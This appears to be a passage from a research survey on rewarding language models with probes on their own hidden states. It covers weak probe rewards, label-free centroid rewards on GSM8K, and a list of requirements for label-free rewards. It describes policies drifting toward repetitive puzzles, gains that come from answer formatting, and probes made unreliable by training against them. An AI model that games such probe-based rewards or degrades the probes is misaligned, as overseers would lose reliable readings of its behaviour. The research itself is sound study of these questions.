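The probe's balanced accuracy was only 0.65, where guessing would give 0.5, so a weak reward can still produce a real gain. Some of the gain may have come from the penalty for puzzles that didn't run, since the share of valid puzzles rose from 67% to 91%. The policy also became repetitive, with about 74% of its puzzles about sorting, up from 32% before training.

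Using the lower of two probes' scores reduced the share of problems about sorting, but only to 69%, and the share with the right difficulty fell to 17.3%. It helped more with puzzles for a larger solver, where the most common topic's share fell from 67% to 54%. A stronger penalty for moving away from the original model also kept the problems more varied but reduced the gain in difficulty.

Zhang and colleagues used no labels. They sampled several responses to a problem and took the hidden state at the last token of each. They then found the center of these states, giving less weight to outliers, and rewarded each response for being close to it. The idea is that correct solutions end in similar states while incorrect ones are scattered. Policies trained this way on GSM8K did slightly better than those trained with a rule-based checker. For example, Qwen3-0.6B scored 61.3% with this method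 and 58.4% with the checker.

The evidence for the idea comes partly from 1,000 solutions on GSM8K, of which 913 were correct and 34 incorrect. With so few errors, almost any measure of similarity would place the center among the correct solutions. If most solutions shared the same mistake, the center would probably be among those solutions instead, so the reward may behave much like majority voting. Oddly, on the MATH dataset, the rule-based checker produced an accuracy of 55.6% with the smallest model and 42.1% with one almost three times as large, which suggests that something other than the quality of the reward affected the comparison.

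Hidden states can also help without supplying the training reward. In *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026), a probe predicts the average reward for a prompt, while an automatic checker still assigns the actual rewards. The prediction serves as a baseline, so the policy learns from whether a response did better or worse than expected. In *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (2025), a linear probe on the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct identified correct reasoning about 80% of the time. The probe is meant for choosing among finished responses, which is less likely to amplify its errors than training is.

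Training against a probe can make its readings unreliable, and so can other training that changes the model. Researchers can check for this by using one probe fitted before training and another fitted afterward. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) points out that the two probes provide separate evidence, because the information may still be in the model but lie along a different direction. A probe may also have been measuring something else from the start. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) notes that if the model is supposed to answer truthfully in every example used to fit a probe, the true answer is always the same as the answer the model is supposed to give, so the probe could be tracking either one.

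### Requirements for a reward without human labels

Where no correct labels exist, nobody can check a reward directly. The evidence has to come from similar tasks for which researchers have the answers but keep them from the method. On such tasks, a reward grounded in a base model's own judgment should meet these requirements:

1. People don't use correct answers to choose the layer, the prompt, the meaning of the scale or the time to stop training. Labels from a chat assistant don't qualify as free of human input either, because human feedback helped to train the assistant.
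2. The reading comes from a base model, or at least works about as well on one. Otherwise the reward may be reusing judgments that people supplied during post-training.
3. The reward follows the property named in the prompt even when another is more noticeable, and it changes when the prompt names the other property. It also works when nearly all the examples are of one kind.
4. It is less confident about contested claims than about settled ones.
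5. It produces larger gains than random rewards or practice with the answer format. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) shows why the second comparison matters. After training on GSM8K, accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 13 points under strict grading, but by only 3 points under lenient grading, so most of the gain came from presenting answers in the expected form.
6. An independent measure of quality keeps rising along with the reward, even when training continues for longer than an engineer would normally choose. The responses also stay varied.
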